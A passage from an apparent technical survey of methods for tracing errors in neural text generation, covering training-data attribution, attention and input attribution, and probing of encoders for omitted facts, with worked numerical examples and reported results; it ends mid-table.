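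$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that stage of training. In a model with two weights, gradients of (2, −1) and (1, −3) have a dot product of 2 + 3 = 5, which adds 0.5 to the score if the step size is 0.1. A positive total means training on $z$ made $z'$ more probable. In one test, Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of a set of images and ranked every image by its influence on itself. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top fifth of the ranking from influence functions contained less than half.

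The two methods also differ when the data contains near-copies. If hundreds of E2E texts omit the price in the same way, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so its influence in Koh and Liang's sense is close to zero, even though together they teach the model to do the same. TracIn attributes part of the omission to each text.

### Comparing an error with its correction

Both methods look for whatever made an output more probable, and much of that has nothing to do with the error. A text that puts a coffee shop in the wrong area also names the shop and gives its rating, and the examples that taught the model to do those things score highly too. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, cancel this out by comparing the wrong text with a corrected version that is otherwise almost identical. On E2E, their method works as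 follows:

1. Take five BART outputs that contain errors and edit each as little as possible to correct it. One output omits that Browns Cambridge is family-friendly, and the edit adds the word.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one on the corrected texts for a few steps, and the other on the wrong texts.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both copies, and subtract one from the other.
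4. Train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to judge the whole training set.
5. Remove the examples it flags, and retrain the original model.

The score in step 3, for a training example with data $x'$ and text $y'$, is

$$S(x',y')=\ell(x',y';\theta^{\text{correct}})-\ell(x',y';\theta^{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the two $\theta$s are the weights of the two copies. A training text that leaves out family-friendliness should fit the copy trained on the errors better. If its loss is 2.3 under the corrected copy and 2.0 under the other, it scores 0.3. The classifier in step 4 picks up what the high-scoring examples have in common, which helps because single scores are noisy.

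Ladhak and colleagues first tested Contrastive Error Attribution on errors they had planted. In a dataset of news summaries, they chose four pairs of places, such as England and China, and replaced the first with the second in half of the eligible summaries. For each pair, this changed between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training examples. BART, trained on this data, made the same substitutions in its own summaries, and the planted examples were known to be the cause. On mean average precision, where 100 means every planted example ranks above all others, Contrastive Error Attribution scored 93. BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words, scored 13, and TracIn scored 3.

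Without the contrast, the score on one of the pairs fell from 96 to 18. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score on that pair from 2 to 87.

On E2E, removing the flagged examples and retraining cut the semantic error rate from 6.08% to 2.76%. Removing the examples TracIn picked cut it only to 5.08%, while removing those the hand-written rules from 2019 identified cut it to 1.43%. Each method removed the same number of examples, so a smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. The rules reduced errors the most, but they required a manual analysis of hundreds of samples, whereas the new method needed five corrected outputs.

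Real noise was much harder to find than planted noise. Measured against the rules' labels, the method scored 72 on E2E, compared with 66 for TracIn and 50 for a random order. The random order's score implies that about half of the training examples count as noisy, so each method removed roughly half of the data. The retraining result shows that the removed examples contributed to the errors as a group, but not which of them led to a particular omission.

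Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes noise in the training data causes the errors. If the data is clean, or the model has learned a misleading pattern from correct examples, removing examples may not help. The method always ranks some examples highest, whether or not they are noisy, so only the retraining step tests whether the data was at fault. The assumption is doubtful for BART's omission of Turkey, because Faille and colleagues chose WebNLG for its low noise.

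### Keeping the supported words

Removing a whole example also discards its correct parts. In WikiBio, 62% of the reference texts mention something that is not in the table, but most are partly correct. The text about the cyclist Kian Emadi gives a birth date and a nationality that the table lacks, while his name and occupation match. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels each word as supported or unsupported. A program gives a word a high score if it appears in the table, or if it often occurs alongside the same table entries elsewhere in the dataset. The program then averages the scores within each statement, so that a whole phrase gets the same label. Its labels agreed with human ones for 87.5% of words, but it found only about 60% of the unsupported words.

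The decoder has three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. Each has its own state, and the decoder uses their weighted sum:

$$d_t=\omega^{\text{con}}_t d^{\text{con}}_t+\omega^{\text{hal}}_t d^{\text{hal}}_t+\omega^{\text{flu}}_t d^{\text{flu}}_t$$

During training, the content and fluency branches each get a weight of 0.5 when the next word is supported. When the next word is unsupported, the hallucination branch replaces the content branch, so the content branch is never trained to produce Emadi's birthday. The user sets the weights when the model generates text, and Rebuffel and colleagues chose 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

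| WikiBio texts | Unsupported words (automatic labels) | Texts that people judged factual | Table cells mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 23.8% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Standard model | 4.2% | – | – |
| Standard model trained without the unsupported words | 0.7% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Three-branch model | 1.4% | 76.6% | 4.46 |

Deleting the unsupported words before training produced the most factual texts, but they were short and less fluent. For the art historian Wayne R. Dynes, the model trained this way wrote only that he is a professor. The three-branch model's texts contained about as many facts as the human-written ones.

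Rebuffel and colleagues also compared an earlier model with several branches but no such labels. Unsupported words made up 8.0% of its output, so the branches alone do not prevent hallucination. Both ways of using the labels reduced hallucination, which supports the view that unsupported words in the references cause much of it. The first column is biased in favour of the two models trained with the labels, because the same labelling method was used to compute the scores, but the human judgements do not have this bias.

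### Models can reduce or amplify the noise

The standard model had far fewer unsupported words than the references it learned from, but dialogue models have produced more unsupported content than their training data. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that should base their replies on a given passage. Two linguists judged samples of human and generated replies for three datasets. The table gives the percentage of replies with any unsupported content, including opinions.

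| Replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA, built on BART | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL, GPT-2 with control codes | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

The models trained on the same dialogues, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as their design or pre-training. CTRL's codes steer it towards the passage, and on Wizard of Wikipedia it hallucinated much less than people did. But 42% of its replies there, though faithful to the passage, did not fit the conversation, mostly because CTRL had copied large parts of the passage.

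Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the amplification, but did not test them: early mistakes that lead to later ones, a training objective that has to fit every noisy reply, random sampling of words, and habits from pre-training. Predictability may also matter, because models may amplify noise that follows a pattern and fail to reproduce much of the rest. About half of the hallucinated human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience. Such remarks fit almost any conversation, while a birth date missing from the input is much harder to guess.

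Even accurate training texts can cause errors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a question-answering model trained on a mixture of facts it had already learned and new facts. Its accuracy on other previously learned facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the new facts were left out of training. The paper did not test data-to-text generation, but a WikiBio reference could have a similar effect if it includes a true birth date that is missing from the table.

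### How well attribution works on newer models

Recent tests still show large gaps between attribution scores and known causes. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that one leading method found fell from about 90% to below 10%. Most other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. BM25 did well, helped by the distinctive names in the documents.

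Yu and colleagues found that the evidence is in a few words of each document, and that averaging over the whole document obscures it. The usual loss weakens it further because the gradient for a word is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word, so a fact the model has learned well produces almost no gradient. Using a loss without this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. This should help with tracing hallucinations, which consist of particular words. An omission has no words to score, so tracing one still seems to need a corrected version for comparison.

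Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested the contrast on pre-training data in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small language models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and kept the facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. Then they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the true statement minus their influence on a false one. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one part. Some of these may be real causes, because removing the sentences that mentioned both parts lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%.

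A method similar to Contrastive Error Attribution needs no corrected text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to make a generated text more probable and another to make it less probable, then ranks the training examples by the difference in loss between the two copies. In a small retraining check, removing the top-ranked examples made the text less probable than removing those that BM25 picked. Because the method uses no correction, it traces the whole text rather than the error in it.

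Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of compute even in research on grammar, where *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours for it. A successful check also doesn't explain why the examples have their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to find training examples that make models behave worse, and retraining confirmed the effect. But the scores did not show what made those examples influential, and the most influential ones differed between models.

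### When nobody can search the training data

All these attribution methods need the training examples, and most also need the model's weights. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own data-text pairs has both, so they can apply Contrastive Error Attribution to those pairs even if the pre-training data is secret. The method will not find causes in the pre-training data.

Attributing a model's outputs to its training data is harder when the data is hidden than when the weights are. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained substitute models on the same data as a hidden model. The substitutes gave similar attribution scores only if they belonged to the same family of architectures. The approach assumes full access to the training data, since those are the examples it scores. *DataDignity* (2026), which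 tests how well methods trace a response to its source document, also supplies the full set of candidate documents.

When a model's training corpus is private, researchers can use an open one instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does this for models that behave badly in general after narrow fine-tuning. It identifies the kind of document that may have shaped the models, but cannot establish that they ever saw the documents it found or learned the behaviour from them. *GRASP* (2026), which presents another attribution method, warns that scores are not definitive evidence that a single document caused a behaviour, and recommends reporting negative controls.

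Outsiders cannot trace a wrong temperature in a weather forecast to the pre-training data of a model like GPT-4.1. They can still test whether an example text in the prompt caused the error by correcting or removing the example and generating the forecast again.

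## Can attention or input attribution show where a wrong word came from?

Training examples can show how a model learned to make an error, but not what information it used when it wrote the wrong word. Some researchers look for that in the attention weights. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation via Jointly Learning the Segmentation and Correspondence* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of errors from an encoder-decoder with attention and copying. The E2E input describes The Mill, a riverside restaurant with English food, moderate prices and a customer rating of 1 out of 5. The model called it "a low-priced restaurant in the city centre that delivers take-away". The price and the location contradict the data, and the take-away service is a hallucination.

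Shen and colleagues printed the attention weights for the word "low" and found that the decoder was attending to records other than the price. They concluded that learned language patterns influenced the text more than the data did. The weights are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. A rating of 1 out of 5 is low, so the decoder may have taken "low" from the wrong record. The price may also have reached the decoder through another record's vector, because the encoder reads the records as one sequence in both directions and each vector can carry information about its neighbours.

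The copy switch gives a second clue. It adds little for "low", because none of the listed values contains that word, so the decoder must have generated it. A generated word can still depend on the data, since the decoder also uses the weighted average of the records to generate words. The switch is more useful for names and numbers. Suppose a report says a player scored 50 points when he scored 15, and copying contributed 0.72 of the 0.725 probability of "50". The model then almost certainly copied the number from another record. The attention weights are good evidence of which one, because this kind of copying model uses them directly as the copying probabilities.

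### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain predictions. Its models classified texts, answered questions, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Most had the same type of encoder as Shen and colleagues' model. If the weights explain a prediction, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

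The first test compared attention with how sensitive the prediction is to each word and how much the prediction changes when that word is removed. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation), ranged across the datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and sensitivity, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and removal. Sensitivity and removal generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and sensitivity rose to 0.48–0.84.

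For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. One film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model attended strongly to "waste" when it judged the review negative. They searched for very different weights and found a set that favoured "was" but gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the model's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by a median of 0.006. The results were similar for many other inputs. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words decide the answer.

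Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first result but object to the second. A trained component computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace replaced its output separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce the replacement weights. With only two possible answers and an average of 179 words per review, many weightings will give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

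They ran four tests of their own. On some datasets, models with equal weights for all words did almost as well as normal ones, so little can be learned about attention from those datasets. On one task, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones. Retraining the same model from eight random starting points also changed the weights, in some cases a lot. Next, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked to a degree, but moving the weights as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace had usually changed the predictions.

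In the remaining test, they supplied fixed weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
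| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task, but a word can be a good clue in general without being the reason for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation only has to be plausible or has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed. Diagnosing an error requires a faithful explanation, and they agree that the alternative weights they found are a reason for caution there.

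Neither paper tested text generation, but their results suggest that an attention map is more trustworthy when the encoder encodes each record separately, as in Wiseman and colleagues' basketball model, than when it mixes records, as in the model that described The Mill.

More recent evidence also suggests that averaged attention reveals little. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were told not to use. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over many attention heads, the parallel attention units within each layer, so individual heads may still differ between the two outcomes.

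### Measuring the effect of each record

Input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output word. The most direct method is erasure, which removes one record and measures the change in the word's log-probability:

$$E(r)=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},s)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},s\setminus r)$$

Here $s\setminus r$ is the set of records without $r$, and the text so far, $y_{<t}$, stays the same. A positive score means the record made the word more probable. Erasure is a causal intervention on the input, whereas an attention map is only an observation. Erasure also suits structured data, because a restaurant's data is still a normal input after one attribute is removed, while removing a word from an article often makes it ungrammatical.

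Like other tests that remove one cause at a time, erasure can miss duplicated causes, such as the two triples that mention Istanbul in the Atasoy example. Removing records in pairs would solve this, but a basketball game with 628 records has 196,878 pairs, each requiring another run of the model.

Gradient times input is a cheaper approximation. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, define it as

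$$S(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}q(y_t\mid x)\cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for input word $i$ and $q$ is the model's score for the output word, before it turns the scores into probabilities. This gradient concerns the input vector instead of the model's weights, and its dot product with the vector estimates how much the score would fall if the vector shrank to zero. One calculation gives the scores for all the input words, and adding up those of a record's words gives a score for the record.

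The estimate assumes that the output score changes in a straight line, which it rarely does. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 4 as an input vector grows to half its normal size, and then levels off. At full size the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the word no credit at all. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input $\bar x$, such as a row of mask symbols, to the real one:

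$$IG(x_i)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}q\big(y_t\mid \bar x+a(x-\bar x)\big)\,da$$

The number $a$ is the position along the path, from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real one. In the example, with zero as the neutral input, this method assigns the word the full 4 points. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of positions and averages the results.

To find out why a model preferred a wrong word to the right one, Yin and Neubig use the same kind of contrast as Contrastive Error Attribution. They subtract the score for an alternative word, called the foil. With erasure, the contrastive score for a wrong word $w$ and a right word $v$ is

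$$E^*(r)=E_w(r)-E_v(r)$$

A positive score means that the record favoured the wrong word over the right one.

These invented numbers show how this could work for The Mill. After "the mill is a", the model gives "low" a probability of 0.40 and "moderately" 0.10. The researcher then removes one record at a time.

| Record removed | Probability of "low" | Probability of "moderately" | Erasure score for "low" | Erasure score for "moderately" | Contrastive score |
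|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type: restaurant | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| Rating: 1 out of 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 1.39 |
| Price: moderate | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 1.61 | −1.83 |

Ordinary erasure makes the restaurant record look most important for "low". But this record supports "low" and the correct word, "moderately", equally, perhaps because the model often mentions prices when it describes restaurants. The contrastive score ranks the rating highest. The price record favours "moderately", but not strongly enough.

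With these numbers, Shen and colleagues' reading would be at least partly wrong, because the rating record helped produce the error. If their reading were right, the model would favor "low" by a similar margin whatever the records contain. A researcher could test this by replacing the price and rating with those of other restaurants while keeping the text so far the same.

### Does the contrast help?

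Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and a similar language model. They used pairs of sentences in which changing one word makes the grammar wrong, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The clue to the right word here is "teenagers". Contrastive scores picked out such clues better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. Ordinary scores often favour the word just before the prediction, which narrows down the grammar of the next word but helps little in choosing between two words that both fit.

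This test measures agreement with what people think should matter, but a model might choose the right word for another reason. In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive form. For erasure, the contrastive form raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%.

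GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word in half of the examples, which are the ones that matter for tracing errors. On these, the students performed close to chance. They were right 48.3% of the time without an explanation and 52.3% with either contrastive method. Still, the attribution scores suggested a reason for some mistakes. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender earlier in the text had often influenced it.

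### Data or text so far?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much of each word choice comes from the input and how much from the text so far, in models that translate English into French. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the most probable word and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that fed it. If a unit receives 0.8 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the first two get 0.6 and 0.2, and the third gets nothing because this version counts only positive contributions. The total stays constant, so at every step $t$

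$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{prefix})=1$$

where the source is the sentence to translate and the prefix is the translation so far.

The source's share generally fell as the translation grew longer. To test how models respond to a misleading prefix, Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source's share dropped sharply, even when the false beginning was a single word. It stayed highest in a model that had learned to cope with imperfect prefixes by training on whole translations it had generated itself. Earlier work had found that such training also reduces hallucinations. Models trained on more data also relied more on the source.

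These shares depend on the rule for dividing the scores. Voita and colleagues also tried counting negative contributions, but the results seemed unreasonable to them. The rule they chose would give no weight to a price record that counted against "low".

Dale, Voita and colleagues checked whether a low source share also marks natural hallucinations in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022). They computed the source share with ALTI+, which breaks each layer's output down into contributions from individual words. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) had introduced ALTI+ and found that the source contributed almost nothing to artificial hallucinations. The new test used 3,415 German-to-English translations, including 323 that professional annotators had judged to be hallucinations. Dale and colleagues set each detector to catch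 90% of the hallucinations and counted how many of its alarms were correct.

| Detector | Precision, translations entirely unrelated to the source | Precision, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the words | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| Source share | 67.4% | 12.5% |
| Similarity of the two sentences, from a separate model | 70.3% | 25.9% |

The source share worked well for detecting translations that had nothing to do with the source, but it was no better than log-probability when some hallucinations were only partial. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over all the words hides the few bad ones. Translations with milder errors had about the same source shares as correct ones. Most data-to-text errors are also mild, such as one wrong price or name in a text that otherwise follows the data, so an average over the text would probably miss them. A share for each word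 might work better, but a number copied from the wrong player would still depend heavily on the source.

The advantage also depended on the language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison for 18 translation directions and found that log-probability was a more stable detector of hallucinations than the source share. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had done well in an earlier study of one language pair, was close to chance. But *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) found that a detector using the pattern of word contributions beat strong alternatives on English–Chinese and German–English. Even a good detector only shows that a contribution pattern accompanies hallucination, and both could result from some other fault.

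### Running the model without its input

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, used a more direct way to separate the two sources of information. They ran BART with and without the article it was summarising. At each word, they compared the full model's probabilities with those of two models that saw only the summary so far. One was BART before fine-tuning, and the other was the summarisation model itself. The distance between two sets of probabilities is

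$$D(P,Q)=\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they share no possible word. The table shows the results for XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries. About 8% of the word choices fell between the four groups.

| Which model agrees with the full one without seeing the article? | Share of word choices | Likely origin of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.6% | general language patterns |
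| Only the fine-tuned model | 2.1% | summaries seen in fine-tuning |
| Only the model before fine-tuning | 2.5% | text seen in pre-training |
| Neither | 69.6% | the article |

In a summary about London's mayoral election, "Khan" after "Sadiq" belongs to the first group because both models could supply it without the article. "Cameron" after "David" belongs to the last group. Its probability was 0.01 before fine-tuning and without the article, and 0.99 in the full model. The phrase "letters from African journalists" belongs to the second group. It comes from a standard opening found in 0.5% of the training summaries.

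This method separates two explanations that an attention map cannot. If a restaurant generator built on BART wrote "low-priced" with no input, and BART before fine-tuning did not, the habit would probably have come from the restaurant texts. Xu and Durrett recommend the method for other kinds of generation and note that it needs no retraining. A model that can predict a word without the data may still use the data when it has it, so they claim only that the text so far is enough to produce the word. A researcher would also have to check that the generator behaves sensibly with an empty input, as they did for BART.

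### Testing explanation fidelity

Attribution methods often disagree, so their scores need checking against the model's behaviour. For generated words that depended on the article, Xu and Durrett ranked the article's words by each method. They then measured how well the model could predict its original choice when shown only the top-ranked words, and how much the prediction worsened when those words were masked. They repeated both tests with whole sentences to check that ungrammatical inputs were not distorting the results.

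Integrated gradients did best overall, with gradient times input close behind. Erasing one word at a time did worse when the tests masked many words together, even though the tests also work by removing words. This may be because the article contains duplicate clues.

The two kinds of test measure different things, as the election summary shows. When the model was given only the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. Masking "minister" in the full article left the probability at 0.99. The word was nearly enough to produce the prediction but was not necessary for it. By contrast, giving the model only "Khan" had no effect on the probability of the first part of "Sadiq", but masking "Khan" lowered that probability from 0.97 to 0.38.

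Even an accurate attribution can leave an error unexplained. One article reports that the horse Valegro will retire after the Rio Olympics, but the model's summary says that the horse's rider, Charlotte Dujardin, will retire. Xu and Durrett found that the word they examined depended on two sentences together, one about Dujardin's victories with Valegro and one about the horse's last Olympics. The model gave the word a probability of 0.63 with both sentences, but at most 0.01 with either alone. This shows which sentences the model combined, but not why it wrote that the rider would retire instead of the horse.

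*ContextCite* (2024) attributes a language model's statement to parts of its context. It tests fidelity differently, by removing random parts of the context and checking whether the attribution scores predict the change in the statement's probability. A method does better on this test if it estimates the small effects accurately as well as the largest ones. ContextCite may need more removals when the parts are single words instead of sentences, perhaps because a statement can depend on many words. A table has the same problem if each cell counts as a part.

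*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to estimate influence from attention weights. Attention serves here only as a signal that takes little compute, and researchers can check its accuracy by removing parts of the input. The Inseq toolkit makes several of the older methods easy to run. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses it to compute gradient scores, integrated gradients and erasure, and has a language model describe the results in words.

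### Tables, triples and missing facts

Very little of this research uses structured data. The main experiments cover translation, summarisation, classification and language modelling, and even recent methods for language models mostly treat the context as ordinary text. In 2020, Faille and colleagues suggested gradient-based analysis as a possible way to explain data-to-text models. Schmidtová (2023), in *Semantic Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, proposed starting the search for the sources of data-to-text errors with attention maps, but relying mainly on probing. She warned that attention maps can mislead. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) describes the causes of errors in neural networks as hard to find, but uses text plans instead of input attribution.

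The lack of work is surprising, because records are easier to remove or replace than words in an article. For E2E, a complete erasure analysis of one word takes at most eight extra runs. Errors in such data are also easy to recognise, so a researcher could compare many wrong and right prices and check whether their attributions differ.

Omissions are harder to trace because, here too, they leave no output word to score. In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues instead measured how much the model used each source word across the whole translation. This was the best of the omission detectors they compared, although omissions were generally harder to detect than hallucinations. For BART's text about Nurhan Atasoy, such a score might show that the triple about Turkey contributed little. That would hardly add to what the text already shows, and the low score could result from either a weak encoding or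 a decoder that ignored a good one.

The contrastive method can do more if the researcher supplies the missing words. They would compare the probabilities of the original text and a version that names Turkey, as in the test of the decoding strategy, then remove the triple about Atasoy's residence in Istanbul and repeat the comparison. Both versions mention Istanbul, so much of the effect of removing its triple cancels out. If the original is no longer more probable, the city probably led the model to skip the country. The result could depend on where the second version mentions Turkey, so the researcher should try several wordings.

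This would identify a cause in the input, but not whether it has its effect in the encoder or the decoder.

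## Does the encoder lose the facts that the text leaves out?

BART's decoder can access the triples only through the encoder's vectors, so if those vectors barely represent Turkey, the decoder is unlikely to mention it. Faille and colleagues looked for signs of this loss by probing, which tests whether a program can read a given piece of information from a model's internal vectors. They concluded that the encoder plays an important role in omissions and distortions. Their study is unusually thorough, but its results support a weaker conclusion than that.

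### What a probe can and cannot show

Most probes are small classifiers. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the vectors from one of its layers, and labels each vector with a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The classifier learns to predict the label from the vector, while the model stays unchanged. If the classifier does well on new examples, the vectors probably contain information about the property.

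*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recommends comparing a probe's score with a lower and an upper bound, because a score of 87.8 means little by itself. The lower bound can come from training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Such probes often do better than expected, because random vectors still carry a lot of information. The upper bound can be human performance or the score of a model trained specifically to predict the property from the original input.

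A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with probes that predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early pre-trained language model. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

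| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe does almost as well on the meaningless task as on the real one, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo's vectors represent. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Researchers still check selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, warns that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features.

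Even a selective probe only shows that information is present. The model may not use that information, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of the method. Experiments that edit the vectors have had mixed results. In one that he reviews, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed properties that a probe could read easily, and the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

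### How Faille and colleagues labelled the omissions

Faille and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BART, which has 400 million parameters, on 47,000 WebNLG pairs. The model then generated 71,644 texts from 16,657 sets of triples in WebNLG and 6,000 in KELM, a dataset based on Wikidata.

To find omissions, they used a program from *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021), a paper that compared 25 systems from the WebNLG competitions. The program searches the text for each entity in the input and accepts approximate matches. It flagged at least one omission in 46% of BART's texts. Three students then spent 587 hours checking 12,886 of the flagged texts and labelling each entity as mentioned, omitted or distorted.

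| Source of the input | Flagged texts checked | With an omission | With a distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, training set | 5,526 | 23% | 13% |
| WebNLG, development set | 661 | 26% | 15% |
| WebNLG, test set | 3,440 | 62% | 74% |
| KELM | 3,259 | 81% | 97% |
| All | 12,886 | 48% | 51% |

About a third of the flagged texts contained neither type of error. The program had reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.74 on earlier WebNLG data, but its F1 score on BART's texts was only 0.58. That score is probably too high, because the students checked only the flagged texts and didn't count any omissions in the others.

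The BART model was also not a particularly strong generator. Its BLEU score was lower than those of BART systems in the WebNLG competition that were pre-trained on extra data. Better models might omit different facts for different reasons.

### Does an omitted entity have a weaker encoding?

The first probe has no parameters to train, so it cannot memorise anything. It rests on the idea that if the encoder represents an entity weakly, replacing that entity with a special "unknown" token should hardly change the encoding. Faille and colleagues encoded each set of triples three ways: unchanged ($g$), with an omitted entity replaced ($g^{\setminus o}$), and with a mentioned entity replaced ($g^{\setminus m}$). They repeated the last step for each of the $K$ mentioned entities and checked whether

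$$\text{sim}(g,g^{\setminus o})>\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{sim}(g,g^{\setminus m_k})$$

To compute the similarity, they averaged each encoding into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Suppose replacing Turkey in the Atasoy triples gives a similarity of 0.97, and replacing the three correctly mentioned entities gives 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. Turkey's similarity is then higher than the mentioned entities' average of 0.94, as predicted.

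The table shows how often the pattern held, in percent. The pattern would hold about half the time if omitted and mentioned entities did not differ. "Familiar" and "new" refer to whether the topics and entities in the test set also occurred in the training data.

| Model and labels | All | Training | Development | Test, familiar | Test, new | KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
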